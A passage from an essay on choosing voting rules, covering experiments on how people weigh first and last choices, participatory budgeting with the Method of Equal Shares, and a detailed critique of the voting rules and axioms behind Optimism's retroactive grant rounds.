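Ambuehl and Bernheim (2021), in *Interpreting the Will of the People*, put questions of this kind to 405 students in Zurich. Each student chose how to assign tasks to five online workers after seeing how each worker ranked the possible assignments. The assignments appeared only as geometric symbols, so students could not overrule a worker's preference because of their own view of a task, such as filtering hate speech. One student in four was matched with a real group, whose rankings were hidden among the others, so any answer might take effect.

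Three of their 17 main profiles match the examples above:

| Rankings | Head-to-head winner | Borda winner | Fewest last places | Students' answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × X, Y, Z; 3 × Z, X, Y | Z | X | X | X 86%, Z 13% |
| 2 × X, Y, Z; 3 × Z, Y, X | Z | Z | Y | Y 61%, Z 38% |
| 1 × X, Y, Z; 4 × Z, Y, X | Z | Z | Y | Z 70%, Y 29% |

Even when four of the five workers had the same first choice, 29 percent of the students chose a different option for the group so that the fifth worker would not get their last choice.

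Ambuehl and Bernheim then matched each student to the one of 22 rules that best fitted their answers. For 62.5 percent, this was a rule that awards points by position and gives second place more than half as many points as first. Such a rule puts more weight on avoiding last choices than on granting first choices. The two most common rules, the Borda count and one that comes close to minimising last places, together accounted for between 30 and 40 percent of students, depending on the method of classification. Fewer than 5 percent followed pairwise majorities and about 1 percent followed plurality. Counting every possible rule that elects the Condorcet winner raised the majoritarian share to only 10.6 percent.

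The classification fits well. For 42 percent of students, all 17 answers matched one of the listed rules. The average student departed from their rule about as often as someone who chose at random on 1.7 of the profiles and followed the rule on the rest. A search for popular rules missing from the list found only one of any importance. It matched just under 5 percent of students and differed from a listed rule on a single profile.

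The students also decided which of the five largest Swiss parties, again disguised, should receive a donation on behalf of five citizens. Here the share who put extra weight on avoiding last choices was 13.6 percentage points lower. The rule inferred from a student's task assignments still predicted that student's donation choices with a score of 0.76, compared with 0.33 for guessing. In further experiments, 805 Americans and 712 Swedes allocated money to charities, and the two countries did not differ significantly. Only 8.0 percent of the Americans and 5.8 percent of the Swedes chose the Condorcet winner in both profiles designed to detect majoritarians.

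These figures come from the 2021 version. The 2024 revision, *Social preferences over ordinal outcomes*, keeps the main conclusion that most people care more about preventing least-preferred outcomes than about enabling most-preferred ones. The *American Economic Review* published the paper in May 2026. The University of Zurich points out in its summary that most voting methods in use give more weight to enabling most-preferred outcomes, because voters can support candidates they like but have very little opportunity to vote against those they dislike.

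The participants were judging outcomes for people whose honest rankings they knew, whereas voters can misreport theirs, as in the earlier Borda example with five voters. The experiment therefore does not show that elections should minimise last places. The 2024 revision finds that the principles that make manipulation hard lead to outcomes people dislike. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly distinguishes a voting method from a planner's evaluation, and reports Amartya Sen's argument that a planner may be justified in using information beyond rankings, such as how well off people are. An organisation can use the experiment to decide what a good result looks like, but it still has to find a rule that produces such results when voters are strategic.

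### Legislators and what the public expects of them

Legislators, who write election laws, might judge differently from students. In *Politicians' Social Welfare Criteria*, Ambuehl, Blesse and colleagues (2023) invited all 2,588 members of Germany's federal and state parliaments to take part in a shorter version of the experiment, and 423 did. For each of six profiles, the legislators decided which of three disguised political foundations should receive 30 euros on behalf of five citizens. On average, they too put substantially more weight on sparing people their last choice than on giving them their first. This tendency was strongest in the centre parties and weakest in the parties furthest to the left and right.

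One possible explanation is that legislators think a last choice hurts people more than a first choice pleases them. The researchers checked this by asking how much citizens would pay to bring about or prevent each donation. Adding up those estimates would have led to far more majoritarian decisions than the legislators made. The legislators seem to have cared about how evenly the outcome treated people, as well as about the total benefit.

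Ambuehl and colleagues found no significant difference between the legislators' decisions and those of the general public. Yet members of the public underestimated how much legislators, and even other members of the public, favoured compromise, although they were paid for accurate guesses. A committee that relies on its own impression of what members want could easily make the same mistake.

Only 16 percent of the legislators responded, and those who didn't might have answered differently. The researchers adjusted for age, education and party, but not for any special interest in questions of this kind. The stakes were also tiny. A legislator who gives up a first choice for the sake of five strangers might be less willing to compromise on a law their own voters care about.

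### What happened in cities that changed their voting rule

Criteria for voting rules can be tested in participatory budgeting, in which residents vote on how to spend part of a city's budget. Most cities fund the projects with the most votes, but several have used the Method of Equal Shares, which divides the budget equally among the voters. In 2024, Joshua Yang and colleagues reported an experiment with a fictional city vote in which participants considered Equal Shares the fairer rule. The participants also wanted the money spread fairly across districts and types of project, but neither rule guarantees this if the ballots do not reflect that wish.

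The Polish town of Wieliczka was the first to use the method, in its 2023 "Green Million" vote. According to *Wieliczka Zielony Milion* (2023), the method significantly reduced the share of voters who had no influence on the result and selected projects from the south of the municipality that the usual rule would have left out. The Swiss city of Aarau combined the method with a ballot on which voters distribute points. *Upgrading Democracies with Fairer Voting Methods* (2025) reports that more projects won with the same budget and that the winners represented a broader range of areas and preferences.

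Other cities can test Equal Shares on past votes without adopting it. In *Participatory Budgeting*, Faliszewski, Flis and colleagues recalculated past votes and concluded that Equal Shares would have produced considerably fairer outcomes. They also found that cities could often stop dividing projects into separate votes by district or category. The ballots they collected are in a public library, Pabulib, which has since grown to 1,987 datasets and includes votes from 2026. In 35 of the 201 datasets in its latest batch, the budget covered every project, so the choice of rule made no difference.

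Most of this evidence is about ballots and budgets, though, and gives little information about what residents think. To see why that matters, suppose 100 residents have €100,000 to spend. Sixty approve two projects that cost €50,000 each, and the other 40 approve four projects that cost €10,000 each.

| | Most votes first | Equal Shares |
|---|---|---|
| Projects funded | 2 | 5 |
| Residents with no approved project | 40 | 0 |
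| Spent on the larger group's projects | €100,000 | €50,000 |
| Unspent at first | €0 | €10,000 |

The second row is a good reason to prefer Equal Shares. The first is a much weaker one, because it depends on project prices. If the 40 residents had wanted one project for €40,000 instead of four small ones, both rules would have funded two projects, and Equal Shares would have treated the two groups as before. The number of winning projects is therefore a poor measure of fairness, unless residents say they care about that number.

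Reports of satisfaction need the same care. AGH University's *How to please voters* states that more voters in Wieliczka were satisfied than under earlier counting methods, but bases this on the researchers' analysis of the results. The university also helped to develop the method, and the analysis of Wieliczka appears on a website run by Dominik Peters and Piotr Skowron, who proposed the method. Anyone with the ballots can repeat the calculations, so these ties are no reason to distrust them. But the calculations show how well the outcome meets a formal standard, not whether residents accept that standard. To find out, a city could show residents the table above before the vote, without saying which group they would belong to, and ask whether they accept the standard. It could then ask the losing side again after the vote.

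### Explaining a result to the people who lost

Another way to test a criterion is to use it to justify a result to members. If they adopted the criterion because it expresses their aim, telling them that the winner follows from it should make an unwelcome result easier to accept.

In 2022, Sharadhi Alape Suryanarayana, David Sarne and Sarit Kraus reported experiments with more than 600 people on how explanations of election results affect people's reactions to them. A program generated explanations from properties that theorists consider desirable, and the researchers compared these with explanations written by other people. Explanations raised satisfaction and acceptance when the winner was the participant's least preferred candidate. The program's explanations did about as well as the human ones on both measures and were better at reducing the belief that another candidate should have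 won.

This is encouraging for anyone who has to announce results, but it is an ambiguous test of the axioms. People may accept an outcome because the reason matches their idea of fairness, or because they prefer any clear reason to none. In the vote with 21 members, a well-written explanation might make any of A, B or C more acceptable.

A better test would compare rival explanations. Using invented elections, the club could tell one randomly chosen third of its members that A won on first places, another third that B won on Borda points, and the rest that C won every head-to-head vote, then compare the answers of only those members who had ranked the announced winner last. If they found one explanation clearly more convincing than the others, the club would learn something about its members' aims, but if all three did equally well, it would learn only that members like explanations. The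 results could also supply the weights that Schmidtlein and Endriss suggest giving to axioms.

### Putting the criteria to a vote

An organisation could also ask its members which criteria matter most and let their answers choose the rule. Hannu Nurmi proposed two ways to do this in 2015, and Suzuki, Moretti and Aleandri (2025), in *Ranking alternatives from opinions on criteria*, worked out the theory behind them. In their example, three voters rank six criteria for choosing among seven voting rules. A criterion gets 6 points for each first place, 5 for each second and so on. Nurmi's first method goes down the resulting list and discards the rules that fail each criterion in turn:

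| Criterion | Points | Rules that remain |
|---|---|---|
| Monotonicity | 13 | Copeland, maximin, Kemeny, plurality, Borda, approval |
| An option that most voters rank first must win | 12 | Copeland, maximin, Kemeny, plurality |
| An option that loses every head-to-head vote must not win | 11 | Copeland, Kemeny |
| Condorcet consistency | 10 | Copeland, Kemeny |
| Consistency | 9 | None, so the method stops one step earlier |
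| Pareto efficiency | 8 | Not reached |

Monotonicity eliminates the seventh rule, Dodgson's, which elects the option that needs the fewest swaps on the ballots to become the Condorcet winner. The second method adds up the points of all the criteria that a rule satisfies. Copeland and Kemeny come first again, with 54 points each. *Maximin*, which elects the option whose worst head-to-head defeat is smallest, gets 43 points, plurality 42 and Borda 41.

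Suzuki and colleagues proved that the procedure behind the first method is the only one that satisfies five axioms. One axiom is neutrality between the voting rules. Another requires that, when the criteria fall into only two levels of support, a rule that meets every criterion in the higher level ranks above any rule that does not.

The result depends heavily on who writes the list. Three of the six criteria concern majorities in head-to-head votes or something close to them. Suppose the organisers leave out Condorcet consistency and the criterion about options that lose every head-to-head vote, and the three voters rank the remaining four criteria in the same order as before. Monotonicity then gets 9 points, the criterion about first choices 8, consistency 7 and Pareto efficiency 6. Plurality satisfies all four and now wins under both methods.

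A deeper problem is that the example ranks the criteria with the Borda count, which is one of the seven rules under consideration. Nurmi thought the Kemeny rule more suitable for the first method. To choose between the two rules, the organisation would need further criteria, and a rule for voting on those. The five axioms don't end this regress, because someone could reasonably ask why these five should be decisive. Ambuehl and Bernheim mention a vote that illustrates the problem, in which 22 experts on voting theory used approval voting to vote on 18 rules, and approval voting won.

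The regress is harmless when the usual starting points lead to the same rule. In the example, the Kemeny rule and the Borda count put the six criteria in the same order, so the choice between them does not affect the result. When the starting points lead to different rules, another vote about voting rules is unlikely to help. Test questions are more useful then, because members can say which activity is best for five colleagues without first choosing a rule for counting their answers. Combining conflicting answers still requires a rule, but almost any rule will work if 86 percent of members agree.

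Asking people about outcomes also helps because, as Ambuehl and Bernheim note, they might endorse axioms that contradict each other, or like the sound of a rule until they see what it implies. In an experiment by Grüner and Engelmann, participants did make mistakes when choosing voting rules directly. They knew how benefits and costs were distributed, but their choices would on average have captured only 63 percent of the possible gains. Some choices gave minorities too little protection and others too much.

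### Can such judgements bear the weight?

Sceptics can point out that people's answers depend on how the question is asked. In one case that Ambuehl and Bernheim studied, one worker ranked three options X, Y, Z, another ranked them X, Z, Y, and three ranked them Y, X, Z. When students chose for the group, 63 percent picked X and almost none picked Z. When Z was unavailable but still appeared in the rankings, 57 percent picked X. When Z was removed from the rankings too, 99 percent picked Y, although the workers' preferences between X and Y had not changed.

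This is inconsistent by the standard of independence of irrelevant alternatives, but the students had a sensible reason. They could see from the rankings of Z that one worker disliked Y more than an option that everyone else ranked last, while nobody felt that way about X. They used this as evidence of how strongly the workers felt. This seems to me a reason to revise the criterion, since most of these students evidently did not think Z was irrelevant.

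 The finding also has a less comfortable side, because whoever decides which options appear in the rankings can change the answer.

Other effects of presentation were smaller. The students saw the rankings in one of three layouts, and the Borda count was more common than near-minimising of last places in two of them but less common in the third. People's general statements predicted their choices in particular cases poorly. About 80 percent of the Americans and Swedes said that a compromise candidate whom nobody loves or hates represents the will of the citizens better than a polarising one, but this answer was only weakly related to how they combined rankings.

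Charters, public hearings and complaints about past results are also evidence of what an aim meant, so defenders of test questions exaggerate when they reply that there is no other evidence. But these sources are usually not specific enough to choose between criteria. The Jenkins Commission's terms of reference required "broad" proportionality without defining how broad, and a club's promise of an equal say contains nothing about Borda points. If the person drafting the criterion doesn't ask people at that stage, they have to rely on their own intuitions, which are no less sensitive to framing and come from only one person.

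The answers are a better guide to broad preferences than to exact values. The preference for compromise over majority rule appeared among students, legislators and the public, and in questions about tasks, parties and charities, so a committee can reasonably rely on it if its own members answer the same way. But a change of layout or subject could easily shift the value of a second place from 0.6 to 0.7 of a first. A committee can test whether answers are stable by repeating the question some weeks later with different labels and in a different setting, and give little weight to those that change.

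Who answers also matters. The experiments removed self-interest by having outsiders choose for strangers, but an organisation that asks its own members can only approximate this. If the 60 residents in the budget example say it is fair for their two projects to take all the money, and the other 40 disagree, averaging their answers would repeat the vote that the criterion was supposed to judge. The committee should report the two groups' answers separately and treat a criterion that only the winners accept as unsettled.

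## A full translation examined: Optimism's retroactive grants

Optimism is a blockchain network that has paid developers, researchers and teachers for work that had already proved useful to it. Its governing body, the Optimism Collective, let selected members vote on how to divide the money. In *A Social Choice Analysis of Optimism's Retroactive Project Funding*, Briman, Talmon and colleagues (2025) restated the Collective's aims as formal criteria. They used these criteria to evaluate the rules from the first four rounds of grants and several alternatives, one of which they recommended. They published the aims, criteria, proofs and simulation design, so readers can check each step from the Collective's aims to the recommendation.

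### The grants and the four rules

The first four rounds paid out more than $100 million in OP, the network's currency. The Collective selects the voters, called *badgeholders*, from people with a reputation in the community, and each has one vote. Gitcoin's *Retroactive Funding* reports that 24 badgeholders divided $1 million in the first round. In the third, 145 badgeholders judged 643 applicants, according to Optimism's *RetroPGF 3* (2024).

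Optimism kept changing its voting rule. To see how much this matters, suppose three voters have 100 tokens each. One gives all 100 to project X, and the other two each give 25 to X and 75 to Y.

| Round | How votes become grants | X's share in the example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Quadratic: add up the square roots of the tokens each project receives | 54% |
| 2 | Mean: add up the tokens | 50% |
| 3 | Median of the votes cast on each project, with a minimum of 17 votes | 25% |
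| 4 | Median of all ballots, with a maximum of 500,000 OP per project and a minimum of 1,000 | 25% |

The shares for rounds 3 and 4 leave out the minimums and the maximum. Both rules scale the medians up or down so that they add up to the budget.

The fourth round also changed what people voted on. According to Optimism's *Retro Funding 4*, the manual for that round, badgeholders chose and weighted measures of activity, and software worked out what each ballot implied for each project. Briman and colleagues treat these ballots as ordinary divisions of money among projects. This makes the four rules comparable, but it gives voters a power they did not have. One simulation lets a voter put 90 to 99 percent of their tokens on a single project, whereas a ballot in round 4 could give a project at most 500,000 of the 10 million OP, or 5 percent. (Briman and colleagues put the total at 8 million,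 but the manual has 10 million.)

### Five requirements and what became of them

Briman and colleagues drew five requirements from Optimism's public forums and from conversations with people involved. They do not pair these with their criteria one by one, so the matching here goes by content:

| Requirement | Closest criteria | What the criteria leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Badgeholder responsibility: reputable people vote impartially | Strategyproofness, resistance to bribery | Expertise, conflicts of interest, damage to a voter's reputation |
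| Majoritarian decision-making, to capture the "ground truth" about which projects contributed most | Total L1 distance from the ballots, distance from a simulated truth | The difference between a popular answer and a correct one |
| Iterative decentralisation: the system improves from round to round | None | The whole requirement |
| Equity and balance: one badge, one vote, and no domination by the wealthy | Proportionality, Gini index | Why equal votes should lead to proportional grants |
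| Impact = profit: projects that create value should earn money | Distance from a simulated truth, Gini index | What a project has already earned |

The second requirement combines two aims that can conflict. If 60 of 100 badgeholders overrate a fashionable project, a majoritarian rule should follow them, but a rule for finding the truth should not. The same researchers had kept these aims apart earlier, when they evaluated Optimism's voting rules for the Optimism Foundation as the research group GovXS. GovXS's *Optimism Retro Funding* lists "Majority & Diversity" and "Alignment with Ground Truth" as separate dimensions. It also lists simplicity for voters, which the 2025 paper omits. This is strange because the paper recommends a rule with imaginary voters, especially since Optimism had reported that badgeholders found even the median counterintuitive.

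Optimism's instructions favour the truth-seeking interpretation. *RetroPGF 3*, which set out the design of the third round, asked badgeholders to judge impact instead of expressing their personal preferences. But the paper's definition of strategyproofness assumes that each voter wants the outcome to be as close as possible to their own ballot. A truth-seeking judge who knows that other judges may be better informed wants the right outcome, even if it is further from their own ballot.

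Other changes of meaning come from how the paper classifies its measures. It lists the average L1 distance between the ballots and the outcome under "Fairness and Representation". By this measure, the fairest budget in the earlier library and park example leaves the park voter with nothing. Charts in the appendix also show the largest distance for any single voter, which would at least reflect that person's loss, but the paper doesn't use it in making its recommendation.

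The *Gini index* measures inequality between grants. It is half the average difference between two projects' grants, divided by the average grant, so it is 0 if all projects get the same and close to 1 if one of many projects gets everything. Briman and colleagues introduce it as part of fairness, which suggests that a low value is good. But in their conclusion, they count a high value in favour of their recommended rule because it favours "impactful projects over equal distribution".

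The reason was Optimism's complaint that the third round's grants were too similar, with a top 1 percent project getting only about six times as much as the median one. But the Gini index doesn't measure whether the larger grants go to the better projects. If three projects deserve 50, 30 and 20 percent of the funding, the index is 0.2 when they get those shares, and still 0.2 when the best and worst projects' shares are swapped. Giving everything to one project, even the worst, raises it to 0.67. A better target would be the amount of inequality that the projects' real impact justifies, but setting that target requires knowing their impact.

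The last requirement lost part of its meaning earlier. Optimism defined impact as the value a contributor has created for the Collective and profit as the value they have taken from it, and the grant was supposed to make up the difference. A project that created 100,000 OP of value and had already earned 70,000 would be due 30,000, less than a project that created 50,000 and earned nothing. The paper's version rewards impact alone. Optimism had also left out profit in round 4, when it did not deduct earlier grants, revenue or funding, so the researchers are not solely responsible for the omission.

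### The Majoritarian Phantom rule

Medians are hard to use for budgets because they rarely add up to the amount available. Suppose three voters all want to spend 20 percent of the money on a shared project S, and each wants the rest to go to a different project:

| | S | P | Q | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | 20% | 80% | 0 | 0 |
| Voter 2 | 20% | 0 | 80% | 0 |
| Voter 3 | 20% | 0 | 0 | 80% |
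| Median | 20% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Median, scaled to the budget | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Majoritarian Phantom | 20% | 26.7% | 26.7% | 26.7% |

Scaling the medians gives S five times what anyone wanted. The *Majoritarian Phantom* rule, which Rupert Freeman and colleagues developed, avoids this by adding imaginary votes, called phantoms, that bring the medians to the right total. There is always one more phantom than there are voters, so here there are four, and each phantom gives every project the same amount.

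All four phantoms start at 0. Each project then has seven votes, at least four of which are 0, so every median is 0. The phantoms rise to 100 percent one after another. Once two are at 100 percent and two are still at 0, they cancel out, and the medians are those of the real voters, 20 percent for S and 0 for the others. As the third phantom rises, it becomes the median for P, Q and R, while S stays at 20 percent because all three real votes for it are 20 percent. When the third phantom reaches 26.7 percent, the medians add up to 100 percent and the process stops.

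This rule always minimises the total L1 distance from the ballots, and it is strategyproof if voters judge budgets by L1 distance. If the phantoms stayed fixed, exaggerating could only push a project's median further from what the voter wants. The phantoms move when ballots change, but Freeman and colleagues proved that voters can't gain from this either.

The stopping condition that Briman and colleagues print can't be implemented, because it requires all the phantoms and all the votes to add up to 1. If three voters each divide the whole budget, their votes alone add up to 3, so the condition can never hold. GovXS's *Making Optimism Retro Funding Strategyproof* describes it correctly, with the phantoms rising until the medians add up to 1.

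GovXS also tried the rule on the real ballots from round 4, without Optimism's maximum and minimum grants. The largest grant was 1,394,006 OP, about 4 percent less than the 1,457,783 OP under the scaled median. Optimism's cap of 500,000 OP reduced the largest grant by far more. The median grant rose from about 11,300 to 11,900 OP. Briman and colleagues acknowledge that the practical gains from their rule may be small. It did better than the other rules in their simulations of bribery and manipulation, but its differences from the two median rules on inequality and alignment with the truth were mostly insignificant.

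### Checking the property table

Much of the argument for the rule rests on a table of axioms. These are its entries for five of the seven properties, with those that fail a check in bold:

| Rule | Pareto efficient | Participation | Proportional | Smallest total L1 distance | Strategyproof |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic (round 1) | No | No | No | No | No |
| Mean (round 2) | **Yes** | Yes | Yes | No | No |
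| Quorum median (round 3) | No | No | No | No | No |
| Capped median (round 4) | No | No | No | No | No |
| Scaled median, without cap or quorum | **Yes** | Yes | No | No | No |
| Independent Markets | **Not if projects ≥ voters²** | Yes | **Yes** | No | Yes |
| Majoritarian Phantom | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

The mean is not Pareto efficient when voters judge budgets by L1 distance, as the paper assumes. Suppose three voters want to divide a budget as follows:

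| | Project 1 | Project 2 | Project 3 | Distance from the mean | Distance from the alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Voter 2 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.20 | **0.12** |
| Voter 3 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Mean | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.55 | | |
| Alternative | 0.16 | 0.29 | 0.55 | | |

Moving 0.04 from project 1 to project 2 brings the budget closer to what voter 2 wants and leaves voters 1 and 3 as satisfied as before. The paper's proof relies on the claim that taking money from any project must make someone worse off. This is wrong because a voter who loses on one project can gain just as much on another. Voter 1 wants more for both projects and voter 3 wants less for both, so for each of them the two changes cancel out.

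The scaled median fails more badly. In the example with S, P, Q and R, it gives everything to S, which puts each of the three voters at a distance of 1.6 from their ideal. The Majoritarian Phantom budget reduces each distance to about 1.07.

*Independent Markets* is another phantom rule. Its phantoms all rise at once but at different speeds, so with three voters they are at 0, t, 2t and 3t, each capped at 1. The rule can be inefficient with just two voters and three projects, although according to the table this requires the number of projects to be at least the square of the number of voters. Suppose both voters want 60 percent for X, but one wants the remaining 40 percent for Y and the other wants it for Z. The rule gives X 50 percent and Y and Z 25 percent each. A division of 60, 20 and 20 would reduce each voter's distance from 0.5 to 0.4. The same happens with any larger number of voters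 if each wants 60 percent for X and the rest for a project of their own. It could therefore happen in a round with 108 voters and 229 projects, the size that Briman and colleagues give for round 4.

The last problem is with the definition of proportionality. As printed, it requires that if half the voters want all the money to go to one project, that project gets at least half, whatever the others want. Independent Markets fails this requirement. If one of two voters wants everything for X and the other wants to split the money between Y and Z, the rule gives each project only a third. It is proportional only in the basic sense, which covers cases where every voter supports a single project. The mean satisfies both versions.

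These corrections happen to strengthen the case for the recommended rule. In the printed table, Independent Markets appeared efficient, proportional and strategyproof in rounds of Optimism's size. Brandt and colleagues' impossibility result, discussed earlier with L1 distance, should have raised doubts about that combination. After the corrections, the Majoritarian Phantom rule is the only one in the table that is both efficient and strategyproof.

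### A different reading of fairness

The Majoritarian Phantom rule sacrifices proportionality for that efficiency. If 55 badgeholders want all the money to go to one project and 53 want it all to go to another, the rule gives everything to the first project. Independent Markets gives 51 percent to the first and 49 percent to the second.

Briman and colleagues can point out that the Collective asked for majoritarian decisions. That is a fair defence, but their own list also supports the other result. They write that "impact = profit" parallels both utilitarian and proportional ideas, and their fourth requirement is about balancing power. Depending on which aim comes first, the same research leads to different recommendations:

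| Main aim | Rule | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the majority and discourage dishonest ballots | Majoritarian Phantom | A large minority may get nothing |
| Give equal groups of voters control of equal amounts of money, and discourage dishonest ballots | Independent Markets | Some budgets could be better for everyone |
| Estimate each project's impact | Depends on the errors voters make | Needs evidence about those errors |

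For the second aim, the rule from *Social Welfare in Budget Aggregation* described earlier is probably a better choice than Independent Markets because it does better on total distance.

The equity and balance requirement, as worded, does very little to narrow the choice of voting rule. "One badge, one vote" is anonymity, which all of these rules satisfy, and someone who cares about it could accept either result in the vote of 55 against 53. The researchers could easily have shown badgeholders that example and asked which result they consider fair. They would have learned more from the answer than from the word "equity".

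Proportionality to voters also differs from proportionality to impact. A project that created half of the value should get half of the money under "impact = profit", even if only a tenth of the badgeholders had heard of it, but none of the axioms in the table requires this.

### A simulated truth that favours equal shares

Nobody knows the true impact of the projects, so Briman and colleagues used a random division of the budget as a stand-in for the truth. Each voter's ballot was half this division and half another random division, drawn separately for each voter. They then measured how far each rule's outcome was from the stand-in.

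The noise in this simulation does not average out to zero. The random divisions favour no project in particular, so with many voters their average is an equal split. With m projects, the average ballot for a project whose true share is b therefore tends towards

b/2 + 1/(2m).

If three projects deserve 70, 20 and 10 percent, the average ballot approaches about 52, 27 and 22 percent. Adding voters makes the average more stable but does not remove this error.

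This bias may be realistic, since Optimism did complain that its third round was too flat. Open Source Observer, which analysed the voting data, found that a project in the top 10 percent got 100,000 OP in that round, only about twice the median of 45,000. But someone who believed in this model should double the average ballot and subtract an equal split, rather than choose any of the tested rules. With enough voters, this would recover the truth almost exactly.

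Briman and colleagues report that the Majoritarian Phantom rule came third on this test, behind the quadratic rule and the mean. That ranking is hard to reconcile with their description of the simulation. With many voters and projects, one can calculate roughly what each rule should do. The table gives grants as multiples of the average grant:

| Rule | A project that deserves 3 times the average gets | A project that deserves nothing gets | L1 distance from the truth |
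|---|---|---|---|
| Scaled median | 2.2 | 0.4 | 0.30 |
| Mean | 2.0 | 0.5 | 0.37 |
| Majoritarian Phantom | 2.0 | 0.5 | 0.37 |
| Quadratic | 1.5 | 0.7 | 0.54 |

The quadratic rule should do worst, because taking square roots evens out ballots that the noise has already made too equal. The scaled median should do best. Most of the random amounts are small and a few are large, so their median is below their mean and adds less to undeserving projects. The reported results don't match these predictions, so either the simulation differed from its description or someone misread the results.

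Even a correct ranking would mostly reflect the choice of noise. If errors were scattered evenly around the truth, the mean would have no bias and the scaled median would lose its advantage. The simulation cannot show which rule comes closest to the truth at Optimism without evidence that badgeholders make the kind of errors it assumes.

### Tiny votes and ignored zeros

In the third round, badgeholders could leave projects blank, and the rule took the median of only the votes cast. Optimism's *How to Vote*, the instructions for that round, promised that abstaining would not penalise a project. This requirement mattered because few people could review all 643 applications, but it is not among the five that Briman and colleagues formalised.

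Before the vote, a member of Optimism's forum asked what would stop a badgeholder from giving 1 OP to every project they disliked. The organisers confirmed how the median worked but did not say what would prevent this. *Evaluating Voting Design Vulnerabilities for Retroactive Funding* (Yu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) analyses this weakness. Suppose a project gets votes of 10, 20 and 30, so its median is 20. If two opponents who would otherwise have abstained each give it a tiny amount, the median falls to 10.

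The damage can be much worse when there is a large gap between votes. In an example from Yu and colleagues, four voters give a project 0 and four give it 100, so the median and the mean are both 50. One more vote of 0 reduces the mean to 44.4 and the median to 0. A mean that ignores blank ballots has a milder version of the problem. With votes of 10, 20 and 30, it falls from 20 to 12 when the two tiny votes are added, whereas a mean over all voters would hardly change.

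Both papers model the third round's rule as ignoring zeros as well as blanks, but in practice an explicit zero counted. In the forum discussion of *RetroPGF 3*, the organisers explained that 16 votes of 0 and one of 5 million OP would produce a median of 0. Opponents of a project could therefore openly vote 0 instead of casting tiny votes. This makes the weakness harder to fix, because a badgeholder who has studied a project and found it worthless should be able to vote 0, and that ballot looks the same as one cast to help a favourite.

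The minimum of 17 votes created the opposite problem. If 16 badgeholders gave a project 50,000 OP each, it received nothing. If a seventeenth then voted 0 because they thought it deserved nothing, the project qualified with a median of 50,000 OP. Another forum member noticed this risk before the vote. The minimum was supposed to stop a few friends from deciding a project's grant, but it also led applicants to send badgeholders many messages asking for votes. Some badgeholders felt the round had become a popularity contest.

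Counting every blank as a zero would stop both tricks, but under an ordinary median it would also eliminate most grants. *Opening the RetroPGF ballot box* (2024) counted 21,813 votes on 643 projects, or about 34 per project. With 145 badgeholders, the median for a typical project would be 0. The Majoritarian Phantom rule can still distribute the whole budget, because its phantoms keep rising until the money runs out. But counting blanks as zeros would still treat a voter who had never heard of a project like one who thought it worthless, which breaks the promise about abstaining and puts little-known projects at a disadvantage.

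Yu and colleagues, whose work Optimism partly funded, tentatively recommend the quadratic rule, which does poorly in Briman and colleagues' table. Their main evidence is a simulation with 133 voters and 374 projects that measured how much coordinated attacks changed the grants. When projects colluded, this change scored about 0.25 under the quadratic rule and more than 9,000 under the mean and median.

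The formulas for the attacks make the contrast much less impressive. Under the quadratic rule, only the colluding projects' supporters change their votes, and everyone else votes honestly. The printed formulas for the mean and median replace every other vote with a tiny constant, which erases the honest votes. A score of about 9,200 is roughly what would result if four of the 374 projects shared the entire budget. Almost any rule would score badly if nearly all the honest votes were removed.

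The quadratic rule is vulnerable to vote trading, as Yu and colleagues also describe. A voter who gives 100 tokens to one project adds √100 = 10 to its total. If two voters with different favourites agree to split their tokens equally between both projects, each project gets √50 + √50 ≈ 14.1 instead of 10. Yu and colleagues suggest changing the voters often to make such bargains harder to sustain. This would conflict with the wish for experienced badgeholders, and it would be worth testing before anyone relied on it.

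### What Optimism has done since

The fourth round showed that changing the ballot can matter more than changing the formula. According to *Retro Funding 4*, Optimism's review of the round, badgeholders spent an average of two hours voting instead of 16, and 71 percent of those surveyed thought that voting on metrics measured impact more accurately. The top 20 percent of applicants received about 70 percent of the money. Briman and colleagues compared rules for a fixed type of ballot, so they could not have recommended this change.

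In round 5, voters judged projects again, but within categories and with the help of guest experts, according to Cervone's *Opening up the ballot box (RF5 edition)*. Open Source Observer reports that in round 6 voters also set the total budget, which was the median of their proposals between 1.1 million and 3.5 million OP. Optimism's *Retro Funding 2025* then restated the purpose of the grants as correcting market failures by rewarding useful work that would otherwise be unprofitable. This purpose is closer to the original idea of filling a gap than any of the formal criteria were.

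In January 2026, Optimism's *Season 9* (2026) announced that the programme would pause for at least 12 months. Optimism wanted to focus on developing its core software and winning business customers. It had concluded that coordinating many separate teams was inefficient and did not meaningfully increase decentralisation where it mattered. Under the new plans, voters would no longer decide how to spend money but could veto particular spending decisions by the company that develops the software. The announcement does not mention the choice of voting rule as a reason for the pause.

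Optimism's *Collective Year 4 Budget Update and Year 5 Budget Outlook* (August 2026) gives the most recent figures. The programme has committed 81.4 million OP, or 9.5 percent of its allocation, and the other 777.6 million remain in reserve. Optimism had said in January, however, that it might propose using some or all of the reserve for other purposes. It forecasts no new retroactive grants in the year to April 2027.
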